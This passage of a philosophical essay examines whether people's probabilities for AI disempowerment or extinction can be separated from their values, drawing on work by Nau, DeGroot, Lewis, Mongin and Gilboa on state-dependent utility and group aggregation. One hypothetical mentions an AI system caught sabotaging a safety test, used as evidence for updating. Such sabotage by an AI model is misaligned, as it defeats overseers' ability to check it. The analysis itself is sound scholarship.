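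Nau and McCardle (1991) extend this approach to markets and games. They replace expected-utility maximisation with the principle of no arbitrage, which requires that no set of trades give an outsider a sure profit. Lena satisfies this principle if she prices tickets on D and K at 11 and 89 cents, whatever beliefs and values led her to those prices. Nau and McCardle regard personal probabilities and utilities as inseparable and to some extent indeterminate.

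This is a good defence of using the product for a person's own decisions, at least when money has some value in every state. It works less well for extinction. If money is worthless to Lena after extinction, her bets imply a probability of zero for extinction, and no sum paid then could match the value of anything else she might care about. This does no harm when she is deciding about the farm, because the farm would also be useless to her after extinction. But if she is deciding whether to support a law that would make extinction less likely, the observer has to measure her concern by how much money she would spend today.

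Nau's argument also doesn't establish the sceptic's conclusion. A shopkeeper can sell apples by the bag without knowing how many are in each bag or what each one weighs, but it doesn't follow that the bags contain no definite number of apples.

### Comparing likelihoods without prizes

A critic of the first premise could say that credences come from judgements about what is more likely, and that these judgements don't depend on preferences. Baccelli names the mathematician Bernard Koopman, writing in 1940, as an early member of the school that takes these judgements as basic data. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave a well-known version of this approach in a 1970 textbook.

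DeGroot began with a person's judgments that one event is "at least as likely as" another, and required these judgments to obey a few axioms. The person can compare any two events, and nothing is less likely than an impossible event. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and neither can C and D. If A is at most as likely as C, and B is at most as likely as D, then "A or B" is at most as likely as "C or D". Another axiom deals with infinite sequences of events. The last adds a device like a spinner that is equally likely to stop anywhere on its dial. DeGroot proved that if a person's judgments satisfy these axioms, exactly one probability distribution fits them.

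Comparing D with a spinner lets Lena give her credence an exact number. If she says only that she thinks K more likely than D, her credence in D could be anything below one half. When she says "20 percent", she means that D is exactly as likely as the spinner stopping in a particular fifth of the dial. She wins no prize if it stops there, so the value of a dollar in D doesn't affect the comparison. She can make the same comparison for extinction, even though no ticket could measure her credence in it.

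A sceptic may ask what "more likely" means if Lena's preferences don't settle it. DeGroot treated the relation as primitive, so he left it undefined. This isn't an objection in itself, since every theory has some primitives and Savage's was preference. Savage's own complaint, that the method relies on introspection, is a better objection. Lena could satisfy all of DeGroot's axioms with comparisons she makes up on the spot and never acts on. They would give a unique probability, but it would represent only the answers she gave.

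Unlike DeGroot, Koopman allowed that a person may be unable to compare some propositions. He compared the rest with sets of equally likely alternatives, such as the tickets in a fair lottery. This gives each proposition a lower and an upper number, which are equal only if the person's comparisons are fine enough. Lena might be sure that D is more likely than a 15 percent sector of the dial and less likely than a 25 percent sector, but have no opinion about the sectors in between.

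Philosophers have recently returned to this approach. In a 2019 handbook chapter on comparative probabilities, Konek examines three ways of explaining what credences are in terms of a person's comparative beliefs, including his own, which he calls epistemic interpretivism. All three rely on representation theorems, so they have to answer Meacham and Weisberg's objections too. But they avoid the problem of state-dependent utility because comparative beliefs don't involve prizes.

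### Credences as states of mind

Realists can also reject the first premise by pointing to people who have beliefs but lack the preferences that would reveal them. In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes but can still think rain likely and snow unlikely. They concluded that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept rather than define it by bets or preferences. Most people are in a similar position when asked to bet on human extinction, because they would have no use for any prize after it. They can still have a degree of belief about extinction if the monk can have one about rain.

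Tsakas similarly treats a person's "actual belief" as real but not directly observable. He points out that if there is no actual belief, there is no corresponding actual utility function either, so it makes no sense to say that a wife prefers her husband's recovery to his continued paralysis. The sceptic about Lena's credence would likewise have to deny that there is a fact about whether money would mean less to her under AI rule. She could seemingly know this by thinking about what she would buy.

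Realists need to explain what, besides preferences, reveals a person's credences. Meacham and Weisberg mention connections between belief and perception, memory, anger and fear. Many people would leave a room rather than brush a cockroach off a desk, although they know it is harmless. Anyone who inferred their beliefs from this choice alone would be wrong. Suppose Tom, like Lena, would pay 11 cents for the ticket, but says the chance of D is 56 percent. If both learned from a reliable source that humans would keep control, Tom would probably be more surprised than Lena. They would also disagree about how strong the evidence is. A sceptic has to treat these as differences in talk and temperament, since their bets match.

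A spring scale's reading depends on both an object's mass and the local strength of gravity, so a heavy object on the Moon and a light one on Earth can give the same reading. We still treat mass and gravity as separate quantities because physicists have other ways to measure each of them. The evidence about surprise and argument similarly gives us another way to measure credences, but a much rougher one. It may show that Tom's credence is higher than Lena's, but it won't show whether hers is 0.20 or 0.22.

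A realist must also say which differences between numerical descriptions matter. Elliott compares credence with length. We can measure length in metres or inches, or use a scale on which we multiply the numbers for two parts to get the number for the whole. On a multiplicative scale for credence, Lena's 0.2 and 0.8 become 10^0.2 = 1.58 and 10^0.8 = 6.31. We multiply these to get 10, the number for certainty, just as we added the original numbers to get 1. Elliott regards the two scales as equivalent, provided the formula for combining credences with utilities changes to match. Zynda's numbers are equivalent to ordinary probabilities for the same reason.

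The rescaled pairs in the sceptical argument differ in more than scale. Take someone with a credence of 0.2 in D, for whom a dollar is worth 1 unit in both states. To redescribe her as having a credence of 1/3, an observer must assign the dollar 0.6 units in D and 1.2 units in K. A change of scale cannot do this because it converts equal values into equal values, just as converting metres to inches multiplies every length by the same number. In Elliott's terms, a proper translation must convert credences by one rule and utilities by another, with neither rule referring to the other quantity. The state-dependent description does not meet this condition, so it attributes a different psychology to her.

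This answers the comparison to inches and feet, but it doesn't prove realism, because Elliott's test presupposes that credence and utility are separate causes of preference. A constructivist denies this and will still count the two descriptions as equivalent. Meacham and Weisberg think we should treat "degree of belief" as a theoretical idea drawn from everyday psychology, and that we need a good deal of empirical work before we can be sure it is viable.

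### Choosing the most reasonable interpretation

David Lewis held a position between realism and constructivism. In 1974 he asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what he believed and wanted. Lewis held that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should make sense of his behaviour. He also required that the beliefs be ones a reasonable person could have formed from Karl's evidence, and that the desires be ones a reasonable person could have. On this view, called interpretivism, a person's credences are those in the best overall interpretation of her, which is based on her evidence, her history and what she says, as well as her choices.

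Lewis's method works well for Mr Smith. Suppose he has seen hundreds of these operations, and half the patients died. On one interpretation, his credence that his wife will die is 1/3, and money would mean just as much to him without her. On the other, his credence is 1/2, and he would enjoy everything half as much without her. Both fit his bets, but the second also fits what he has seen and is what we would expect of a husband, so Lewis's method selects it without further bets.

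For Lena, the method rules out only the more extreme interpretations. Her bets would fit a credence of 0.9999 in D if a dollar there were worth about 1/80,000 as much to her as a dollar in K. That is hard to believe if she expects to live comfortably in D and still have things to buy. But the evidence about AI doesn't single out one reasonable credence the way the surgeon's records do. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration studied much the same material and still ended with very different credences, and a charitable interpreter could hardly call either group unreasonable. Lena's own statement that the chance is 20 percent may therefore be the main evidence of her credence, as long as it fits the rest of what she says and does.

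Lewis took it as an article of faith that two radically different interpretations would never both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He said that a proof that they could would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Without this assumption, interpretivism allows that there may be no fact about whether Lena's credence is 0.18 or 0.22, even though it is definitely not 0.9999.

### Whether wishes count as preferences

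The second premise is true of choices between available acts, but it is less clear that these are the only preferences. Meacham and Weisberg use "preference" for a disposition to behave a certain way, but they note that others use it for a state of mind, such as the one a person expresses by sincerely saying she would rather see a show than stay at home. In the second sense, people have preferences about things they can't affect, including the weather and the result of an operation that is already over.

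If preferences include such wishes, they may determine Lena's credence in D. Her answer to the earlier question about an imaginary coin toss and her ticket price of 11 cents would together imply a credence of 0.20. For extinction, she would have to compare risks instead of prizes, as in the earlier choice between eliminating the risk from AI and eliminating the risk from an asteroid.

The sceptical argument seems to use "preferences" in two senses. The second premise requires the narrow sense, in which only available acts count. But the first premise is implausible in that sense, because it implies that a completely paralysed patient, who can't act, has no credence in his own recovery. A constructivist would say that the patient has a credence because he would choose certain bets if he could move. That is sensible, but it appeals to choices he can't make, and once we allow those, the second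 premise no longer holds in general.

The sceptic's best response is that we usually learn about wishes by asking, so if we trust Lena's answer about an imaginary coin, we might as well trust her when she says "20 percent". This is a fair point against anyone who hoped to avoid verbal reports by using hypothetical preferences. Baccelli accepts that solving the problem takes us beyond choices, and considers this the main conceptual lesson of state-dependent utility, because it shows a limit of economists' practice of studying preferences only through choices. But the point about asking doesn't help the sceptic, who argued that Lena's preferences don't determine her credence, not merely that we have to ask her about them.

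Constructivists can also enlarge the set of available acts. Tsakas says his proxy method still works if a belief is only a parameter that gets its meaning from a model of choice. A constructivist could therefore define Lena's credence in D by her bets on whether a forecast drawn from an urn was real, provided she had no stake in the forecast.

### Whether any prize keeps its value

The third premise is strongest for extinction, because hardly any prize would matter to Lena afterwards. Even the archive of human culture might not keep its value, since how much an enthusiast cares about an archive might depend on whether anyone would be left to read it.

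Relief from pain is a better prize than money for measuring credence in comfortable disempowerment, because an hour of toothache seems about as bad under AI rule as under human control. Suppose Lena could choose between relief from such an hour if D happens and the same relief if a spinner stops in a certain sector. If relief is worth the same to her in both states, she will be indifferent when the sector covers a fifth of the dial, which matches her credence of 0.20. With dollars instead of relief, she would be indifferent at a ninth. The observer would have to make sure that the toothache wouldn't be cured anyway under AI rule. He would also have to assume that pain matters equally in the two states, which her choices can't confirm.

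That judgement is about Lena's values, and it creates a difficulty for the sceptic. The rescaling proof applies to every event, including rain. If the lack of a proof that prizes keep their value is enough to remove Lena's credence in D, it also removes her credence in rain. De Finetti's followers may accept this without inconsistency. But a sceptic who wants to doubt only credences about AI has to explain why a constant value for money is a better assumption for rain. The obvious explanation is that rain hardly changes what money can do for Lena, whereas AI rule might change it a great deal. The sceptic cannot use this explanation, because it compares what a dollar is really worth to her in different states, and the sceptic denies that there are facts about that.

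### One "20 percent" and four possible faults

Even if the sceptical argument fails, Lena's "20 percent" may be a poor guide to what she believes. A critic who says that her credence isn't well defined might mean any of four things.

| Claim about Lena | What supports it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| She has no credence in D | All three premises of the sceptical argument | Nothing, except to ask for ticket prices instead |
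| She has a credence, but her choices don't reveal it | The rescaling proof, if realism is true | Asking her, or bets on a proxy |
| Her credence is imprecise | Comparisons that she can't make | More evidence or more thought |
| The event is vague | Futures that are borderline cases of D | A sharper definition |

The rescaling proof shows that 11 cents is compatible with many credences. Concluding that she has none also requires the first premise, which critics easily overlook when they move from the second claim to the first. Because that premise is doubtful, the second claim is more plausible. If it is right, her statement adds information that her bets lack. The statement could still be dishonest or careless, but she would have a credence for it to describe.

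The third claim does not depend on the value of money. Lena may be unable to say whether D is more likely than the spinner stopping in a 20 percent sector. An observer can enlarge the sector to 21 percent to find out whether she considers them equally likely or has no definite view. If she had considered them equally likely, she would now consider the spinner stopping in the larger sector more likely than D. If she still can't say, her credence is imprecise, and her most accurate answer may be "between 15 and 25 percent".

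Values can be imprecise as well. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* describes how to use a set of probabilities, a set of utilities or both to represent someone who has no preference between some options. Lena might buy the ticket at any price below 8 cents, sell it at any price above 14 cents, and have no view about prices in between. If a dollar is worth exactly half as much to her in D as it is otherwise, these prices match credences from 0.15 to 0.25. If she is instead undecided about whether a dollar in D is worth half as much or just as much, the range widens to 0.08–0.25. An observer's uncertainty about Lena can look like imprecision in her credence, because he might be unable to narrow it to less than this range even if she has an exact number in mind.

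The fourth claim concerns the words "permanently lose control". Suppose AI systems make every important decision, and a human parliament has the legal power to dismiss them but hasn't used it for 300 years. Lena could know all this and still not know whether it counts as D. She might have exact credences of 0.15 in the clear cases and 0.10 in borderline ones like this. Her answer could then be anything from 15 to 25 percent, the same range as before, but for a different reason. To find out which reason applies, an observer can describe one future to her in complete detail and ask whether it is a case of D. If she hesitates, the event is vague. Vagueness also differs from the problem with labels such as "catastrophe", which each person may apply sharply but with a different cutoff.

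How much each fault matters depends on the outcome. Extinction is fairly well defined, apart from puzzles such as whether a frozen embryo or a computer copy of a brain would count as a surviving human, but people's choices reveal almost nothing about their credence in it. A proxy or an imaginary coin toss might measure a person's credence in comfortable disempowerment, but that event needs a much more careful description. Both credences are probably imprecise. A survey would get clearer answers if it replaced "disempowerment" with an exact account of who could overrule whom, but defining "extinction" as carefully would improve the answers very little.

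## When a decision needs beliefs apart from values

Lena could decide whether to move to a farm without separating her credences from her utilities, and many individual decisions are like this. The separation matters when someone else wants to combine her beliefs with different values, or when a group has to make one decision based on its members' beliefs and values.

### One person choosing for herself

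The ticket buyer would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in comfortable disempowerment (D), so a dollar there counts a quarter as much in her decisions as a dollar if humans keep control (K). Suppose she has to choose one of three savings plans, and that within each state every extra dollar is worth the same to her. The last two columns give each plan's expected utility under two of the descriptions that fit her ticket price.

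| Plan | Pays in K | Pays in D | Credence in D 0.20, dollar worth the same in D | Credence in D 0.71, dollar worth a tenth in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | $100 | $0 | 80 | 28.6 |
| Mixed | $40 | $200 | 72 | 25.7 |
| Steady | $70 | $70 | 70 | 25.0 |

Every number in the last column is the one beside it divided by 2.8, so the plans keep their order and she should choose the growth plan either way. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, treat only the products of probability and utility as meaningful when utility may depend on the state, and they represent a person's preferences without separating the two. Baccelli accepts that the products are enough to predict most of the behaviour economists study, but objects that using only the products abandons the aim of finding out what people believe.

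He also notes that Karni found exceptions in strategic settings that unfold over time. Karni's insurer, which has to predict how a customer will respond to a new policy, is in such a setting.

### Learning leaves the ambiguity in place

As in the exchange-rate example, more evidence doesn't help an observer decide which description of the ticket buyer is right. Suppose the buyer reads that an AI company has caught one of its systems sabotaging a safety test. Everyone agrees that this report is three times as likely if the world is heading for D as if humans will keep control. By Bayes' rule, her odds on D triple under either description.

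| Value of a dollar in D (in K = 1) | Credence in D before | Credence in D after | Most she will now pay for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 43 cents |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 43 cents |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 43 cents |
| 1/10 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 43 cents |

The evidence multiplies the product for D by three in every row, so the four versions of her still behave alike. Wakker and Zank prove that a person can update this way without prior probabilities, by multiplying her product for each state by the likelihood of the evidence in that state. This works only if the evidence bears on which state is actual and not on the details within a state. They conclude that Bayesian updating depends on the sure-thing principle rather than on prior probabilities.

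An observer can still learn from the change in price how strong the bettor thinks the evidence is, though not how likely she thinks D is. The odds implied by the ticket rose from 1:4 to 3:4, so she must consider the report three times as likely in D as in K, provided the report didn't also change what a dollar is worth to her in either state.

The four descriptions imply different prices for the ticket if she adopts someone else's probability outright. Suppose a panel she trusts announces that the chance of D is 10 percent, and she accepts that figure. She will pay at most 18 cents for the ticket if a dollar is worth twice as much in D, 10 cents if it is worth the same, 5 cents if it is worth half as much, and 1 cent if it is worth a tenth as much. Anyone who wants to predict her reaction to the panel has to know which row describes her.

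### Two experts who bet alike

A government seeking advice is in a worse position than the ticket buyer, because it wants to combine an expert's beliefs with its own values. Suppose it is considering a rule that would certainly prevent D. It considers D five times as bad as the rule's drawbacks, so the rule is worth adopting if the chance of D without it is above 1 in 5. It consults two researchers, Ines and Viktor.

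| | Ines | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in D without the rule | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Value of a dollar in D (in K = 1) | 1 | 1/9 |
| Most they will pay for a $1 ticket on D | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| How bad they think D is (cost of the rule = 1) | 15 | 3 |
| Expected benefit of the rule by their own values | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected benefit by the government's values | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Both researchers would recommend the rule and would keep recommending it until its cost rose by half. A government that knew only their ticket prices and recommendations could not tell them apart. But given its own values, the government should reject the rule if Ines is right about the chance of D and adopt it if Viktor is right.

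If the government infers a probability of 0.10 from the ticket price, it gets the correct advice from Ines but the wrong advice from Viktor. If it follows their recommendations instead, Viktor's is correct and Ines's is wrong, because the government adopts her view that D is 15 times as bad as the cost of the rule.

Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a reason why the government might prefer its own values to Ines's but not its own beliefs to hers. People can claim authority over what they value, but not over facts, because logic and evidence can show them to be wrong. Mongin also admits that the line between values and beliefs is blurred. A large fortune is less desirable to someone who knows he will die tomorrow, so his wish for money depends partly on a belief.

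The government's rating of D may depend on beliefs in the same way. Suppose it rates D as five times as bad as the rule because it expects AI systems to neglect people. If Viktor has good evidence that they would not, the government should let him correct that expectation before it applies its values.

### Agreeing for different reasons

People who decide together may agree on what to do but disagree about why. Suppose Hana and Idris both want to slow AI development. A short slowdown would lower each one's utility by 1 unit and prevent a disaster that might otherwise happen.

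| | Hana | Idris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in disaster without a slowdown | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.255 |
| How bad the disaster would be | 10 | 500 | 255 |
| Expected loss from carrying on | 5 | 5 | 65 |

Hana thinks the disaster is likely and moderately bad, while Idris thinks it is unlikely and immensely bad. Each expects to lose 5 units if development continues at full speed, so each would accept a loss of 1 unit to slow it, and they could sign the same petition. But if Hana learned that the chance of disaster was 1 percent, her expected loss would fall to 0.1 units and she would no longer support the petition.

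Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term "spurious unanimity" for this kind of agreement, where people share a preference but not the reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to bring in many foreign goods and techniques, which they hope will replace the old way of life. The rest love the old way of life and expect only a little more convenience. He argues that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

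In an AI version, one person longs for AI successors and another dreads them. Both might favour a slowdown, she because she thinks it gives people time to build worthy successors, and he because he thinks it will prevent any from taking over. At least one of them is wrong about what a slowdown would do, and if they settled that question, they would stop agreeing about the policy.

Mongin criticizes the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. He argues that a preference alone is not a reason, so an outside observer who wants to justify a choice has to look at people's reasons. When those reasons conflict, they give the observer no grounds for preferring either option.

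He separates this from the question of who has the right to decide. If all members of a parliament vote for a slowdown for different reasons, those differences do little to undermine the parliament's authority to impose one, but they weaken the argument that a slowdown must be wise because everyone wants it.

### Averages that overrule everyone

A natural way for a group to decide is to average its members' probabilities, average their utilities, and maximise expected utility with the results. For the short slowdown, this method leads to the same choice that Hana and Idris make, since the group's expected loss from carrying on is 0.255 × 255, or about 65 units.

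Now suppose that only a long slowdown would prevent the disaster, and that each of them would lose 8 units from it. Both would rather carry on, because they expect to lose only 5 that way. But the group's expected loss from carrying on is 65, so it imposes the long slowdown that neither member wants. Its expected loss is so large because the average combines much of Hana's pessimism about the chance of disaster with much of Idris's horror at the outcome. With equal weights on their probabilities, the group would impose the long slowdown unless Hana's utilities got at least about 96 percent of the weight.

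Averaging people's probabilities and utilities can also lead a group to reject an option that every member prefers. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel to the death. Each gives winning a utility of 1, calling it off 0 and dying −5, so each must think his chance of winning is above 5/6. If a group gave each man an even chance of winning and averaged their utilities, either man's death would have a utility of −2, and the group would call the duel off. The statistician Howard Raiffa found in 1968 that experts may all prefer one option while their average probabilities and utilities favour another. He thought the option favoured by the averages was the right one.

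Using a different formula does not avoid the conflict. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities. They also require the group to adopt any probabilities that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone would prefer another. They prove that the group must then take its beliefs from a single member, whatever the others believe.

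Mongin's paper on Bayesian experts considers a group of two people who have different probabilities and whose utility functions are not rescaled or reversed versions of each other. Both people and the group maximise expected utility with state-independent utilities. The paper shows that the group must copy one member's probabilities and utilities entirely if it has to prefer whatever both members strictly prefer. If it must also side with one member whenever the other is indifferent, no group ranking meets both requirements. With three or more people, the proof that the group must copy one member needs stronger assumptions, which exclude cases where some members' probabilities or utilities are combinations of the others'.

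The example of Hana and Idris shows why the result holds. For the group to respect every preference they share, its expected utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, in the state where carrying on leads to disaster, the sum multiplies Hana's utilities by 0.5 and Idris's by 0.01, so her values count 50 times as much as his. In the other state, it multiplies hers by 0.5 and his by 0.99, so his count about twice as much. The group would therefore need different values in the two states, which a state-independent utility function can't provide.

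A group that accepts state-dependent utility can add up its members' products of probability and utility. Carrying on scores −5 − 5 = −10, the short slowdown −2 and the long one −16, so the group accepts the short slowdown and rejects the long one, as both members do. Mongin proves that this method always respects unanimous preferences, but considers it an unimpressive solution because the sums are consistent with many different probabilities. The group can act, but it can't give anyone else a probability of disaster. If an observer uses imagined choices to determine each member's probabilities, a version of the impossibility result applies again to states in which the members' tastes differ enough.

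### Which agreements should count

Gilboa and colleagues keep the averages and weaken the demand for unanimity. If all members are indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too, but only when the members agree on the probability of each result under both options. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities and its utilities are both weighted combinations of its members'. (Some weights could be negative unless the group meets further conditions.) The condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the gentlemen disagree about who will win, or to either slowdown, because Hana and Idris disagree about the chance of disaster.

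Agreement about probabilities can be misleading, as an urn example from Mongin shows. Suppose one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. Each then says there is a 10 percent chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who had drawn a black ball would have said 90 percent, so both must have drawn white, for a total of two. An observer who hears both answers should therefore be certain that the number is even, even though averaging the answers gives 10 percent.

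*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection, that the weakened condition can force society to follow a shared preference that everyone would drop after pooling their private information. AI companies that keep safety findings to themselves could likewise share a preference that they would drop if they pooled those findings.

Another proposal is to count a shared preference only if some single set of beliefs would justify it for every member. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be wrong, but trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. The duel fails this test because no single set of beliefs can give both men a chance of winning above 5/6. The short slowdown passes because Hana and Idris would both want it at any shared credence above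 10 percent.

Their opposition to the long slowdown also passes this test, since both would still oppose it if they shared Idris's credence of 1 percent. So the test keeps a preference that averaging overrules. The case for averaging is better than the case for the test if the group has good reason to think the true chance is near 0.255. At that chance, Idris himself would want the long slowdown, and his stake is far larger than Hana's. If the group has no such reason, 0.255 is only the midpoint between Hana's and Idris's credences.

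All these tests require knowing what each person believes. Baccelli points out that nobody can apply results of this kind unless they can identify beliefs, and Mongin sets state-dependent utility aside in a footnote. Suppose an observer assigns Idris the same credence as Hana, 0.5. To keep his preferences among the three options the same, the observer divides his utilities in the disaster state by 50 and nearly doubles those in the other state. Idris's loss from the disaster is now 10 units, the same as Hana's, and his expected loss from carrying on is still 5. On this description, the two agree about the chance of disaster, and their unanimity no longer rests on conflicting beliefs. Whether the agreement is spurious depends on Idris's actual credence, which the observer can't infer from these preferences.

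### Reporting a range with its assumptions

An analyst who can't separate an expert's beliefs from her values could publish several probabilities, each with the values it assumes. For the ticket buyer, the analyst would list 0.11, 0.20, 0.33 and 0.71, each with the value of a dollar in D that makes it consistent with the buyer's price of 20 cents.

This may be all a government needs. If it thinks D is ten times as bad as the cost of a rule that would prevent it, the rule is worth adopting at any probability above 0.10, and every entry is higher than that. If it thinks D is only four times as bad, the probability must be above 0.25. The ticket buyer's credence is that high only if a dollar in D is worth less than three quarters as much to her as a dollar in K. The government can then ask her whether it is, which she may find easier to answer than an open question about the value of money under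 AI rule.

Such a range is easy to misuse. It reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the expert's credence, which may be precisely 0.33. The average of the four entries, 0.34, isn't a meaningful estimate, because it depends on which rows the analyst chose to print. The assumed values are also only there to explain the expert's bets, and the government should use its own values when it makes the decision.

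If no prize would matter to an expert after extinction, a range based on her bets is useless, because it runs from 0 to nearly 100 percent. An analyst does better to publish the probability the expert states and use her bets, where they carry any information, as a check on it. If the ticket buyer gives D a probability of 33 percent and pays 20 cents, a dollar in D must be worth half as much to her as a dollar outside it, which is plausible. If she said 99 percent, it would have to be worth about a four-hundredth as much, and a reader could reasonably ask her why.

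Groups can report ranges too. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a society that keeps a set of probabilities, each a weighted average of its members'. Hana and Idris could then report the range from 1 to 50 percent. This shows their disagreement better than 25.5 percent does, but it doesn't settle what they should do. If the group also averaged their utilities and followed the cautious maxmin rule, it would judge carrying on by Hana's 50 percent alone.

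A government would learn more from the two separate entries, which are a 50 percent chance of a loss of 10 for Hana and a 1 percent chance of a loss of 500 for Idris. If it rates the disaster as a loss of 50 units, its expected loss from carrying on is 25 units on Hana's estimate and half a unit on Idris's. Assuming it rates the losses from both slowdowns as Hana and Idris do, it should accept even the long slowdown if her estimate is right, and refuse even the short one if his is.
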